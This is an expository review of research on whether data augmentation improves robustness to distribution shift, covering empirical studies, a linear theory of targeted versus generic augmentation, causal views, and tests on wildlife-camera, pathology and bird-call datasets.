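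Lower accuracy on unfamiliar poses is consistent with the strict "only if" claim that unmatched augmentations don't help. It is more of a problem for the "if" claim that matched augmentations do help, because a natural shift rarely changes one thing at a time. Photographs taken in the evening may be darker and also show animals lying down. Colour jitter matches the change in light, but if it makes the network worse at unfamiliar poses, the overall result depends on how common each change is. A developer would need to know how the augmentation affects every attribute that shifts, including those it doesn't vary.

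The evidence of harm is weaker than it looks, however, because the error ratio is relative to the model's overall error. The ratios, weighted by the number of photographs in each group, always average 1, so a lower ratio for colour requires a higher ratio elsewhere. If jitter had also cut the overall error from 25% to 23%, a pose ratio of 0.82 would mean an error rate of 18.9%, down from 19.5%. The gain on frame-filling objects is equally weak evidence against "only if", because only 151 photographs have frame-filling as their main factor.

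The validation photographs also come from the same source as the training data, and the factors are about as common in both, so the validation set as a whole is not shifted. The photographs labelled with a given factor can still stand in for a shift towards that factor.

### Conflicting results on natural shifts

Two studies from 2020 used photographs from genuinely different sources and reached opposite conclusions about augmentation. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. The classifiers included 78 standard models, 86 designed to be robust (many of them through augmentation) and 30 trained on much more data. Four of the test sets contained separately collected pictures:

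- ImageNetV2, which other researchers made by repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure.
- ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes.
- ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, which consist of video frames.

Networks' robustness to artificial corruptions such as noise and blur correlated only weakly with their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (0.24) and not at all on ObjectNet (−0.01), though the correlation was higher for the two sets of video frames (0.61 and 0.52). If training against such corruptions taught networks something general, all of these correlations should have been high. Taori and colleagues conclude that there is often little or no transfer from synthetic to natural shifts. Only training on larger and more varied datasets helped under several natural shifts, and the gains were small. At best, it reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points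 to 7.5.

The benefit of a matching augmentation can be narrow. One of their networks, trained on pictures with altered colour saturation, lost only 1% of its accuracy when saturation changed, compared with 12% for the baseline. But it lost 18% on neighbouring video frames, almost as much as the baseline's 19%.

Some augmentations helped on YTBB-Robust. Training on heavily compressed pictures raised accuracy by 6.3 points, which looks like a match between augmentation and shift, since online video is compressed too. But training on greyscale pictures, which have no obvious connection with video, produced the highest effective robustness of the listed augmentations (6.9 points) and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. These gains did not carry over consistently to the other test sets. YTBB-Robust has only 2,530 pictures, and its categories fit ImageNet's poorly, so the gains are weak evidence on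 whether augmentation must match the shift.

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) replied to an early version of that study in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They collected four new datasets, three of which are most relevant here. ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, toys, origami figures and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. StreetView StoreFronts has pictures of shops to classify by type of business, with North American shops for training and French ones among the test sets. Real Blurry Images has 1,000 photographs that were already blurry when collected.

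The table gives error rates in percent for ResNet-50 networks. The first and third columns of figures show performance without a shift.

| Training | Photographs, 200 classes | ImageNet-R | Shops, North America | Shops, France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.9 | 63.9 | 27.2 | 56.7 |
| Speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 | 28.5 | 57.4 |
| Style transfer | 8.9 | 58.5 | 29.9 | 59.3 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 26.6 | 55.4 |
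| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 30.5 | 59.1 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | not tested | not tested |

Combining DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error on ImageNet-R by 10.7 points but made almost no difference on ordinary photographs. The combination also had the lowest error on the blurry photographs. On photographs of French shops, AugMix gained 1.3 points, while the other augmentations made networks worse. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that augmentation can help with natural shifts in texture and fine detail but does little for geographic change.

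### Matching as an explanation

The two studies disagree less about the measurements than about what to conclude from them. Taori and colleagues found that the ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R and none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Concluding that augmentation works therefore depends on treating ImageNet-R, rather than ImageNetV2, as the typical natural shift.

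Matching might explain why the results differ between test sets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that augmentation mainly stops networks relying on texture, or that current augmentations are "not diverse enough to capture high-level semantic shifts" such as a change in building styles. On either explanation, augmentation helps when it imitates the shift. AugMix and DeepAugment distort textures and fine detail, which also differ in paintings and blurred photographs, but neither can make a Canadian pharmacy look like a French one. The baseline's error roughly doubled in France, so a lack of room for improvement is not a good alternative explanation.

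But nobody recorded in advance which augmentations matched which test sets, and some results don't clearly fit the matching explanation. Style transfer should be the closest match for ImageNet-R, which contains many artworks, yet AugMix did almost as well with simple operations such as shifting a picture or reducing its number of tones. Both could be said to match because they disrupt texture, but that is a much looser kind of match. Relying less on texture also doesn't reliably make a network more robust. Gavrikov and Keuper found that no single bias they tested, including the preference for shape over texture, could explain generalisation across their benchmarks.

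ImageNetV2 was meant to reproduce ImageNet, so it has no obvious shifted attribute for an augmentation to match. Saying that augmentation failed there because it didn't match the shift therefore adds almost nothing to saying that it failed.

DeepFashion Remixed, the fourth dataset by Hendrycks and colleagues, is a better test because it changes one known attribute of clothing photographs at a time. For example, networks trained on moderately hidden clothes had to recognise heavily hidden ones. Random erasure, which deletes rectangles from the training pictures, matches that shift fairly closely. The table gives scores out of 100, and higher is better.

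| Training | No shift | Heavily hidden | Not worn by anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77.6 | 41.2 | 50.5 |
| Random erasure | 78.9 | 42.6 | 53.4 |
| Style transfer | 80.2 | 43.2 | 58.4 |
| AugMix | 80.4 | 42.8 | 57.3 |

Random erasure helped with hidden clothes, consistent with the "if" claim, but style transfer helped more. The largest gains were on clothes that nobody was wearing, where style transfer added 7.9 points and AugMix 6.8, though neither augmentation simulates unworn clothes. These gains are counterexamples to the strict "only if" claim. Each augmentation added less than three points without a shift, so general improvement accounts for less than half of the gain. However, the table has no measure of variation between training runs, and Hendrycks and colleagues emphasise that most gains across all eight shifts followed in-distribution performance.

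Matching therefore describes the contrast between artworks and French shops reasonably well but does not predict the results for clothing. Researchers would have to rate the matches in advance to show that matching explains the disagreement, because the distance measure used for ImageNet-C doesn't work on unpaired photographs.

### Augmentation in large pretrained models

Most of the networks in the 2020 studies learned only from ImageNet's roughly one million photographs. Today's large vision models learn from far more, and it isn't obvious that hand-designed variations still add anything. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Meta on a CLIP model, which learns to match pictures with their captions. The team changed the training recipe one step at a time, keeping the computing budget and the 2.3 billion captioned pictures fixed.

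One step added heavy random crops, changes in brightness and saturation, and horizontal flips. It raised average accuracy on six test sets by 0.7 points. Accuracy on ObjectNet, one of the six, rose by 2.4 points, so the other five gained less than half a point on average. Other steps helped more, such as finishing the training on larger pictures (1.4 points).

Bolya and colleagues say that the brightness and saturation changes help with dim pictures and documents. But the gain they highlight was on ObjectNet, whose scenes probably vary more in background and arrangement than in lighting. Heavy crops might imitate some of that variation. Bolya and colleagues added all three augmentations at once, on top of earlier changes, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

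AugMix may help these models less, at least when used after training. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) covers methods that adjust a model to each new picture using altered copies of that picture. It reports that making the copies with AugMix brought little or no improvement over plain crops and flips under most shifts. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because an earlier network misclassified them, AugMix lowered accuracy.

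The benefit can also depend on a model's size. *ForAug* (2025) tests an augmentation that recombines objects and backgrounds, using ten models and five existing sets of augmentations. When the existing augmentations were strong, its benefit on ImageNet shrank for smaller models, which the paper attributes to their limited capacity. This gives some support to Wiles and colleagues' idea that augmentation can use up a network's capacity, though the result concerns in-distribution accuracy.

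Self-supervised models, which learn from pictures without labels or captions, allow a more direct test of why augmentation works. DINOv2, for example, learns to give similar features to different views of one picture. If each view has its own random colour change, the model has to learn to ignore colour. In *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024) also trained a version in which all views of a picture shared the same colour change. This version still trained on varied colours, but it did not have to treat them as equivalent.

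Both versions scored well above 80% on ImageNet with enough training. On six datasets of satellite images and X-rays, the version with shared changes beat the original on five, by 0.5 to 2.3 points. A version with no colour changes, flips or resizing also beat the original on five. Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that augmentation matters more for adding variety than for teaching a model what to ignore. If so, an augmentation could help without matching the shift. But they trained a new classifier on the model's features for each dataset, so the results don't show how well an unchanged classifier would handle shifted data.

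Newer work suggests that the earlier conclusion doesn't hold for every method. *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that removing independent colour changes from a large model's training made its results much worse, both for classifying pictures and for labelling their parts. The paper's explanation is that without these changes, the model can solve its training task by comparing pixel-level details instead of learning what the pictures show. This would be a reason to use colour changes even if colour didn't differ between the training and test pictures.

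One of the few recent experiments to add augmentations one at a time gives more support to the matching hypothesis, though it used scientific images instead of ordinary photographs. *Physics-Aligned Self-Supervised Learning for Scientific Imaging* (2026) reports 66.7% accuracy for DINOv2 with its original augmentations. Adding realistic changes in brightness and contrast raised accuracy to 77.3%, while adding noise made little difference (67.0%). Adding 90-degree rotations lowered it to 57.8%, and adding vertical flips lowered it to 31.3%. The paper's explanation is that rotations and flips conflict with how the instruments record images, whereas brightness and contrast do vary between recordings.

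## Theory: when varying a feature should help

The designers of a mathematical model decide in advance which features differ between domains and which carry information about the label, so they can calculate the effect of each augmentation instead of judging after the results whether it matched the shift. Gao and colleagues built such a model to explain why augmentations like flips do little to improve generalisation to new cameras and hospitals. In their model, the strict claim that augmentation helps only if it matches the shift is true when every training domain supplies unlimited examples, but false when examples are scarce.

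### Four kinds of feature

Gao and colleagues sort features by whether they help predict the label and whether they vary between domains. The examples in the table come from wildlife photographs.

| | Similar in every domain | Differs between domains |
|---|---|---|
| Helps to predict the label | Object features (the animal itself) | Useful domain features (the habitat) |
| Does not help | Noise features (which way the animal faces) | Misleading domain features (the number of trees in view) |

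"Helps" refers to all the domains that exist, not just those in the training data. In a small set of training domains, a misleading feature can look very predictive. Suppose the training photographs come from two cameras, one in a savanna with elephants and one in a forest without them. The savanna camera happens to have three trees in view and the forest camera two, so elephants only appear with three trees. Another million photographs from the same cameras would not change that, because each camera would still have the same trees in view, but photographs from more cameras would, since some savannas have two trees and some forests have three.

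Gao and colleagues call this the finite-domain effect. It makes the number of domains a separate limit from the number of examples, and most of their results follow from it.

### The linear model

In the model, each domain has a hidden list of numbers, μ. Some of them describe useful properties like habitat, and the rest describe misleading ones like the trees. Each number comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². An example from the domain shows these numbers with some random error, which has variance σ²:

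useful features = μ_useful + error

misleading features = μ_misleading + error

Object and noise features follow the same distribution everywhere. The label is a number, not a class:

y = β_object · x_object + β_useful · μ_useful + random error

Here β is a list of weights, and the dot means multiplying each entry by its weight and adding the results. The misleading numbers are not in the formula, so they do not affect the label.

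The trained model is also a weighted sum of features, with the weights that minimise average squared error in training. Its input contains only a noisy measurement of μ_useful, so anything else that identifies the domain will improve its prediction. The misleading features identify the domain in training, so the model in effect memorises which habitat goes with which trees, and that pairing is arbitrary in a new place.

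The ratio γ² = τ²/σ² compares the variation between domains with the variation within each domain. Gao and colleagues assume it is above 1, so two photographs from the same camera tend to be more alike than two from different cameras.

The three types of augmentation differ in which features they redraw at random:

- Generic augmentation redraws the noise features, as a flip does.
- Targeted augmentation redraws the misleading domain features and keeps the useful ones.
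- Domain-invariant augmentation redraws all the domain features, useful and misleading.

All three leave the label unchanged, and the new values have the same overall spread as the old ones. Targeted augmentation therefore matches the shift, and generic augmentation does not. Domain-invariant augmentation doesn't match it either, because it destroys useful information even though it varies the right features.

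### Three theorems

The theorems concern excess error, a model's expected squared error on new domains minus that of the best possible linear model. They assume unlimited examples from each of D training domains and average over which domains are in the training set. There are p domain features, of which p_useful are useful.

Theorem 1 covers training without augmentation when there are fewer domains than domain features:

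excess error ≥ K × (1 − D/p), where K = ‖β_useful‖² × τ²γ²/(1 + γ²)

The proof treats each training domain as one point in a space with p dimensions, and these points span at most D directions. The training domains do not vary in the remaining p − D directions, so the data contains no evidence about how those directions affect the label, and the model gives them zero weight. Because the unexplored directions are random, they contain on average a share 1 − D/p of the squared length of the true weights. The model loses that share, and K is the increase in error if it lost the entire squared length.

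The same bound applies to generic augmentation. With unlimited examples, the noise features already take every value in every domain and have no relation to the label. Redrawing them doesn't change the training distribution, so the model learns the same weights.

Theorem 2 gives an upper limit for targeted augmentation:

excess error ≤ K × [1/D + 2(p_useful + 2) log(4 D p_useful) / (D(1 + γ²r)²)]

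Here r can be any number between 0 and 1 for which D is greater than 2(p_useful + 2) log(4 D p_useful)/(1 − r)². Once the augmentation has redrawn the misleading features, they no longer correlate with the label, so the model gives them zero weight and the problem has p_useful dimensions instead of p. If there are many more domains than useful features, the training domains vary in every remaining direction about as much as domains in general do, so the learned weights are close to the best ones. The limit shrinks roughly in proportion to log D / D.

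With domain-invariant augmentation, the excess error is exactly K (Theorem 4). The model gives zero weight to every domain feature, including the habitat. Training on more domains doesn't help, because the augmentation removes whatever the model could have learned from them.

### A worked case

Suppose the feature variance σ² is 0.1 and the domain variance τ² is 1, so γ² is 10. There are 5 useful features, 500 misleading features and 250 training domains, and the useful weights have length 1. Then K is 10/11, or about 0.91.

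Without augmentation, or with generic augmentation, the excess error is at least 0.91 × (1 − 250/505), or about 0.46. For targeted augmentation, setting r to 0.3 requires more than 243 domains, so 250 is just enough. The excess error is then at most 0.91 × (1/250 + 119.2/(250 × 16)), or about 0.03.

Even the best possible model has an error of 0.09 from the domain features, because its only information about the habitat comes from noisy readings. The last column of the table adds this error to the excess.

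| Augmentation | Excess error | Total error from domain features |
|---|---|---|
| None | At least 0.46 | At least 0.55 |
| Generic | At least 0.46 | At least 0.55 |
| Targeted | At most 0.03 | At most 0.12 |
| Domain-invariant | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Theorem 3 combines the first two theorems to guarantee that targeted augmentation beats no augmentation over some range of D. With these settings, the range is 240 to 311 domains. It is narrow mainly because the bounds are loose. Gao and colleagues also found a substantial gap outside this range in their simulations.

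### Consequences for the two claims

With unlimited examples per domain, generic augmentation produces the same model as no augmentation, so the strict claim that augmentation helps only if it matches the shift holds exactly for generic augmentation. The claim that augmentation helps if it matches the shift holds for targeted augmentation wherever Theorem 3 applies. This second claim would fail if varying all the shifted features were enough to count as a match, because domain-invariant augmentation varies them all and has about twice the guaranteed minimum error of no augmentation.

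That comparison uses only a lower bound for the unaugmented model, but the formulas in the proofs allow a direct comparison. Without augmentation, the model's error reaches the full K only in the directions that the training domains don't cover, and is smaller in the others. With domain-invariant augmentation, the error is K in every direction. So in this setting, domain-invariant augmentation is always worse than no augmentation.

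Realism hardly matters in the linear model. The misleading features would get zero weight even if their new values had a spread that never occurs in any domain, as long as those values averaged zero and were independent of everything else. A feature with zero weight can't do harm, whatever its values. This may explain part of why unrealistic changes such as repainting photographs sometimes work, but not all of it, because a real network has no separate input for "number of trees" that it could give zero weight.

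The model also can't represent wasted capacity, which Wiles and colleagues gave as a reason for irrelevant augmentations to fail. Generic augmentation has no effect here, so the model can't explain cases where an unmatched augmentation makes a network worse.

Targeted augmentation can help without redrawing every misleading feature. If it redraws only 200 of the 500, the remaining 300 leave a smaller version of the same problem, with 305 domain features instead of 505. The lower bound on the error falls from 0.46 to 0.91 × (1 − 250/305), or about 0.16.

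Removing only some misleading features is riskier when they are correlated with each other. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) analyses linear models that fit their training data with the smallest possible weights. In one example with two positively correlated misleading features, removing one raised the model's weight on the other from 2/3 to 1. It also changed the estimated weight of a genuine feature from −2 to −3, which increased the error for groups in which that feature varied a lot. Recolouring objects could have a similar effect if colour and background were correlated in the training data, because the network might rely more on the background.

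### Simulations with fewer examples

Gao and colleagues then simulated the model with limited data. They kept the variances and numbers of features from the worked case, added 500 noise features, and varied the number of domains. The training sets had either 100,000 or 5,000 examples in total, and each augmentation supplied five altered copies of every example. They tested on 1,000 new domains and repeated each simulation with ten random seeds.

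With 100,000 examples, the results matched the theorems. Generic augmentation did no better than no augmentation, targeted augmentation greatly reduced the error, and the error with domain-invariant augmentation stayed high regardless of the number of domains.

With 5,000 examples, generic augmentation did reduce the error on new domains. The model had fewer than five examples for each of its more than 1,000 weights, and it could lower its training error by using the noise features to memorise individual examples. Redrawing those features stopped it from doing so.

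This is an unusually clear counterexample to the strict "only if" claim. The augmentation could not have matched the shift, because the researchers defined the noise features to have the same distribution in every domain and no relation to the label. However, generic augmentation also reduced the error on new examples from the training domains, so the result doesn't refute the narrower claim that only matched augmentations reduce the extra loss caused by a shift.

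With generic augmentation, the error fell slowly as the number of domains grew, and it stayed well above the error with targeted augmentation until there were about 1,000 domains.

Whether domain-invariant augmentation helped also depended on the amount of data. It beat both generic augmentation and no augmentation when there were few domains, but fell behind them when there were more. With few domains, the model had little evidence about how habitat affects the label, so ignoring habitat hurt its performance less than ignoring the trees improved it.

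When there were few domains, targeted augmentation slightly increased the error on the training domains, because memorising the misleading features helps on those domains. A developer who chooses between augmentations by in-distribution accuracy might therefore reject the one that works best on new domains.

### Assumptions behind the results

Several assumptions do most of the work in the theorems:

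- Training and test domains come from the same distribution. A new hospital differs from the old ones only as much as they differ from each other.
- An augmentation can change one kind of feature and leave the rest alone. In the model, the features are separate numbers in a list. In a photograph, the trees are part of the habitat, and the same pixels show both.
- The person who designs the augmentation knows which domain features are useful and which are misleading.
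- Useful features are few compared with misleading ones. In the worked case, Theorem 3 covers five useful features but would not cover nine.
- Training always finds the best weights for a linear model, so network size, pretraining and the order in which a network learns features play no part.

The last assumption is the furthest from practice. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (2022) studies a non-linear network during training, and treats a misleading feature as a noise pattern that recurs in several examples. If the pattern is more common in one class than in the other, the network can learn to classify examples by it. The estimated training time this takes is inversely proportional to the difference in the pattern's frequency between the classes, as long as that difference is large enough to stand out from the other noise. An augmentation that halved the difference would roughly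 double the time before the network relied on the pattern, but might not prevent that reliance. So whether an imperfect match appears to work could depend on when training stops.

*D-GAP* is an attempt to relax the assumption that someone knows which features are misleading. It uses the same four kinds of feature, but sets the strength of its changes by how sensitive the model is to them instead of by a hand-written rule, so it is more a learned method than a heuristic one.

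*Connect Later* (2024) describes a procedure for developers who know something about the new domain. They choose a measurable feature that differs between the training data and the new domain, estimate how its values would have to change to match the new distribution, and make those changes to the training examples. With coloured shapes, they would measure how common each colour is in the new domain and recolour the training objects in those proportions. They can then check the match on the chosen feature before training, but this check, like the similarity measures, requires data from the new domain.

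### Augmentation as an intervention

Another line of theory analyses causes instead of dimensions. *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2020) considers the case where the domain and the label are correlated because they share a hidden cause. For example, doctors may refer the most serious cases to one specialist hospital. Its slides then contain more tumours and also have that hospital's stain colour, although staining doesn't cause tumours. A network trained on slides from several hospitals, including this one, can use the colour as evidence of a tumour.

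The ideal remedy would be an experiment in which researchers sent each tissue sample to a randomly chosen hospital for staining. Colour would then give no information about the patient. In causal terms, this is an intervention, meaning that someone sets a variable from outside so that its usual causes no longer affect it. Developers who only have finished slides can't do this.

Ilse and colleagues argue that augmentation can simulate it. They divide what determines an image into domain features, h_d, and label features, h_y, and write the process that produces the image as a function f. An augmentation acts like an intervention on the domain if it meets this condition:

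augment(f(h_d, h_y)) = f(new h_d, h_y)

Augmenting an image has to give the same result as changing its domain features and then generating the image. If the new domain features are random noise, they carry no information about the hidden cause, so the augmentation weakens the correlation between domain and label.

Rotating a picture of a handwritten digit comes close to meeting the condition, because the result looks like a digit that someone wrote at an angle. Cropping a photograph of a toy does not meet the condition for viewing direction. Changing an image's colours meets it for stain only if a different staining process would have produced the new colours.

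The equation is a more exact version of the requirement that a matching augmentation be realistic and preserve the label. People who understand how the images are produced can judge whether it holds before they see any test results. In some cases, the equation is stricter than necessary. For example, in the linear model of Gao and colleagues, breaking the correlation is enough, even if the new values could never occur.

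*Out-of-distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the causal relation between features and label is the same in every domain. It shows that data from a single domain is then enough to learn a model with the best possible worst-case performance across domains, provided developers have every transformation that alters the non-causal features and leaves the causal ones intact. It also proves that a suitable subset of these transformations is enough. This suggests that knowing what to vary can substitute for collecting more domains. Theorem 2 implies the same. There, redrawing 500 misleading features made 250 domains sufficient for a problem that otherwise had 505 dimensions.

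### Choosing augmentations with a domain classifier

Most developers can't check the intervention condition directly, because they don't have the function that produces their images. Ilse and colleagues therefore propose a practical rule:

1. Split the images from all the training domains into a training set and a validation set.
2. For each candidate augmentation, train a classifier on augmented images to name the domain an image came from, and record its accuracy on the validation set.
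3. Choose the augmentation that gives the lowest accuracy.

If a classifier can no longer tell the hospitals apart, the augmentation has probably disrupted the features that differ between them. The rule uses no images from the new domain and ranks augmentations before anyone measures accuracy on the shifted data. It could therefore provide the advance prediction that most tests of the "if" and "only if" claims lack.

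The method needs at least two labelled training domains, and the candidate augmentations have to preserve the label. Replacing every image with a blank square would reduce the domain classifier to chance accuracy, but it would do the same to the tumour classifier. Someone has to use judgement to exclude such augmentations first.

Ilse and colleagues tested the rule on handwritten digits that differed in rotation or colour, and on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. On the coloured digits and PACS, the domain classifier's accuracy was nearly the same for the leading candidates, so the rule gave little basis for choosing between them.

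The rule has a more basic problem when some domain features are useful. In the worked case, a domain classifier would do no better than chance after domain-invariant augmentation, since no remaining feature would depend on the domain. Targeted augmentation would leave the five useful features, which still contain a good deal of information about the domain. Following the rule would therefore mean choosing domain-invariant augmentation, with an excess error of 0.91, instead of targeted augmentation, with an excess error of at most 0.03.

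The rule is sensible when everything that distinguishes the domains is misleading. That may be roughly true of digits in different colours, but not of cameras in different habitats.

### Augmentations that leave the outcome unchanged

Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025) ask, in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, what happens when developers know only that an augmentation leaves the true outcome the same. In their setting, an input X affects an outcome Y through a function f, and a hidden cause affects both X and Y. Ordinary training mixes up the effect of X with the effect of the hidden cause. An augmentation leaves the outcome unchanged if f has the same value for the altered input and the original. For example, a picture of a cat still shows a cat after it is rotated.

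They show that data augmented in this way has the same distribution as data from an experiment that altered the process producing X. They then prove that, for linear models with normally distributed variables and unlimited data, augmentation never worsens the estimate of f, and improves it unless the augmentation's changes are perpendicular to the features of X that reflect the hidden cause.

Under the theorem, an augmentation improves the estimate if it varies the misleading features, and fails to improve it only if it is exactly perpendicular to them. When there are many possible directions, a randomly chosen one will almost never be exactly perpendicular to another, so nearly any outcome-preserving augmentation should help at least slightly. The theorem is therefore compatible with small gains from augmentations that nobody would call a match.

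Akbar and colleagues similarly advise developers to use outcome-preserving augmentations generously, and they describe trying all the available ones as "carpet bombing". In the worst case, the extra augmentations do not improve the estimate. This advice agrees with Mintun and colleagues' finding that adding dissimilar operations to a scheme does little harm.

The researchers tested the theory in three settings, keeping the augmented datasets the same size as the originals so that extra data could not explain any gain:

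- In simulations with 32 features and 2,048 examples, the augmentation varied all 31 directions that did not affect the outcome. It brought the estimate closer to the true function, and stronger augmentation helped more. Building this augmentation required knowing the true function, which developers never do.
- In a physical experiment, a screen showed images of three by three pixels while a light sensor recorded a voltage. A hidden variable controlled two lights, one affecting the camera that captured the images and the other affecting the sensor. Adding random noise to the images improved the estimate.
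- In Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, colour predicts the label in training but has the opposite relation to it in the test data. Small changes in hue, brightness, contrast, saturation and position gave substantial gains.

The last two results are less clear than those from the simulations. Adding noise to the pixels changes how much light they represent, so it doesn't strictly leave the voltage unchanged. In an ordinary linear regression, this kind of noise would simply shrink every weight by about 9%. The researchers mostly fitted curves instead of straight lines, but some of the improvement could still come from smaller weights and have nothing to do with the hidden cause.

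The augmentations helped on the digits, but they probably overlapped with colour, the misleading feature, because they included a change in hue, even if it was too small to turn a red digit green. Akbar and colleagues comment that the augmentations do not directly manipulate colour. If there were no overlap, the benefit would be evidence against the strict "only if" claim. The researchers applied all five changes together, so the result also can't show whether a shift in position alone would have helped.

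They also propose a stronger method that uses the augmentation's random settings, such as the angle of each rotation, as extra information during training. The angle is random, so it can't be related to the hidden cause. In effect, the method trains the model against the worst augmentation within a certain range. In theory this improves the estimate further, but only under the same condition, so a more extreme augmentation doesn't help if it misses the misleading features entirely.

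### Average and worst-case shifts

The two theories seem to disagree about backgrounds in wildlife photographs. Pasting an animal onto any background doesn't change its species, which is the outcome to be predicted. The result of Akbar and colleagues implies that this should never make the estimate worse. In the model of Gao and colleagues, this counts as domain-invariant augmentation, which is worse than no augmentation when data is plentiful.

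Both results can be true because the papers measure success differently. Akbar and colleagues measure how close a model comes to the true causal function, which is the safest basis for prediction if the inputs might change in any way. Wang and colleagues similarly aim for the best worst-case performance. Gao and colleagues measure average error on new domains of the same general kind. Elephants still live in savannas in those domains, so a model that ignores habitat discards useful information.

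Gao and colleagues argue that for wildlife cameras the average is the better target. A model that relied on habitat would fail if the animals of Kenya and Guatemala were swapped, but nobody expects that shift, and guarding against it lowers accuracy on the shifts that do occur. A developer whose cameras might end up in zoos would choose differently, because an elephant in a zoo can stand in front of any vegetation. Random backgrounds would then match the shift, even though the training photographs and the augmentation had not changed.

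## Tests on wildlife cameras, hospitals and bird recordings

Gao and colleagues also tested their theory on three real datasets, where nobody can be certain which features are useful and which are misleading. They judged this from what people know about wildlife, tissue staining and microphones, and designed one targeted augmentation for each dataset. On new domains, each targeted augmentation beat every other method they compared it with. Some generic augmentations also beat the baseline, though by less.

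### The datasets and their augmentations

The iWildCam training set has 129,809 photographs from 243 fixed cameras, and the test photographs come from other cameras. The animals are often blurred, distant or half hidden, which makes the habitat especially useful for identifying the species.

The targeted augmentation cuts out the animal and pastes it onto an empty photograph from a training camera that has recorded the same species. It can therefore move an elephant from one savanna to another, but not to a forest in Guatemala. Gao and colleagues checked that this rule preserves habitat by testing a second version that pasted animals only within the same country. The two versions scored almost the same on new cameras (36.5 and 36.7).

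Camelyon17 consists of small patches of lymph-node tissue, with or without a tumour. Three hospitals supply the training images, a fourth supplies the images for choosing a model, and a fifth supplies the test images. Laboratories stain the tissue with hematoxylin, which colours cell nuclei blue, and eosin, which colours the surrounding material pink. In the training data, the colours differ between hospitals and also somewhat between tumour and normal patches, so a network can do fairly well by measuring only average colour. The hospitals also treat patients at different stages of cancer, which affects the shapes of the cells, and those shapes are useful evidence. The targeted augmentation, stain jitter, varies the amounts of dye without changing cell shapes.

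Gao and colleagues assembled the third dataset, BirdCalls, from public recordings. It has 4,897 five-second clips from 12 microphones in Hawaii, the Amazon and the northeastern United States, and the task is to identify which of 31 species is calling, if any. The training clips come from nine of the microphones and the test clips from the other three. The network receives each clip as a spectrogram, a picture of how loud each frequency is at each moment. Microphone noise and volume settings are misleading, but the sounds of local insects are useful because they indicate the habitat. The targeted augmentation cuts out the bird call, pastes it into a birdless recording from the same region, and then alters the spectrogram's colours to imitate different volume settings.

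Most of the loss of accuracy comes from the shift, rather than from the test microphones having recorded harder clips. Gao and colleagues checked this by training a network on some of the clips from those microphones, and it identified 84.4% of the remaining ones correctly. A network trained on clips from the original microphones identified 44.6%.

### Scores on new domains

All scores in the table are for new domains. The Camelyon17 score is accuracy, and guessing would give 50%. The other two datasets use macro F1, which rises when a network finds more of the examples of a species and falls when it mislabels other examples as that species. Macro F1 is averaged over species, so a rare animal counts as much as a common one.

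| Training | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | BirdCalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2 | 65.2 | 27.8 |
| MixUp | 28.9 | 69.4 | 26.3 |
| CutMix | 28.4 | 60.9 | not tested |
| SpecAugment | not tested | not tested | 22.8 |
| Best generic augmentation | 33.3 | 75.3 | 31.8 |
| Targeted augmentation | 36.5 | 90.5 | 37.8 |

The best generic augmentation was RandAugment on the two image datasets and a random frequency filter on BirdCalls. It achieved about half of the targeted augmentation's gain on iWildCam and about 40% on the other two datasets. An augmentation could therefore help without being designed for the shift, although the targeted one helped more on all three datasets.

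Some of these generic augmentations may have partly matched the shift. RandAugment changes colours, which could overlap with differences in staining, and a filter that removes high or low frequencies could imitate a poorer microphone. Cutout is a clearer example of an augmentation that helped without matching the shift. It erases a patch of the picture, and it scored 32.6 on iWildCam, 2.4 points above the baseline. Part of the gain may come from flipping, because Gao and colleagues also flipped some of the pictures in every augmented run on that dataset. But flipping doesn't resemble a change of camera either.

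Gains from generic augmentation do not always replicate. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022) found in *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* that RandAugment made almost no difference on iWildCam (32.0 without it and 32.2 with it).

The harmful augmentations probably damaged information that the networks needed. On Camelyon17, CutMix mixes the cell shapes of different tissue samples. SpecAugment blanks out random stretches of time and bands of frequency, which can delete the bird call. It still raised the score slightly on clips from the training microphones, from 70.0 to 71.4, so a developer who tested only on those microphones would have missed the five-point fall on new ones.

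The results fit the narrower version of "only if", which concerns the extra loss caused by the shift, better than the strict version. On iWildCam, networks trained with generic augmentation did about as well on new cameras as their scores on familiar ones would predict. Only the targeted augmentation both raised the score on new cameras and clearly increased effective robustness, which is how far that score exceeds the prediction.

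One result goes against the "if" claim. Gao and colleagues altered the colours of the spectrograms, which was intended to match differences in volume settings. Without pasting, this scored 26.1 on new microphones, slightly below the baseline. The drop could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a benefit. Perhaps volume is only a minor part of the shift.

### Pasting without regard to habitat

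To test whether preserving habitat matters, Gao and colleagues also pasted animals onto backgrounds from any camera, and bird calls into recordings from any region.

| Training | iWildCam | BirdCalls |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| Pasting anywhere | 34.7 | 33.7 |
| Pasting within similar habitats | 36.5 | 37.8 |

Pasting without regard to habitat scored 1.8 points lower on iWildCam and 4.1 points lower on BirdCalls than pasting within matching habitats, so the useful domain features do matter. But it still beat both the baseline and the best generic augmentation.

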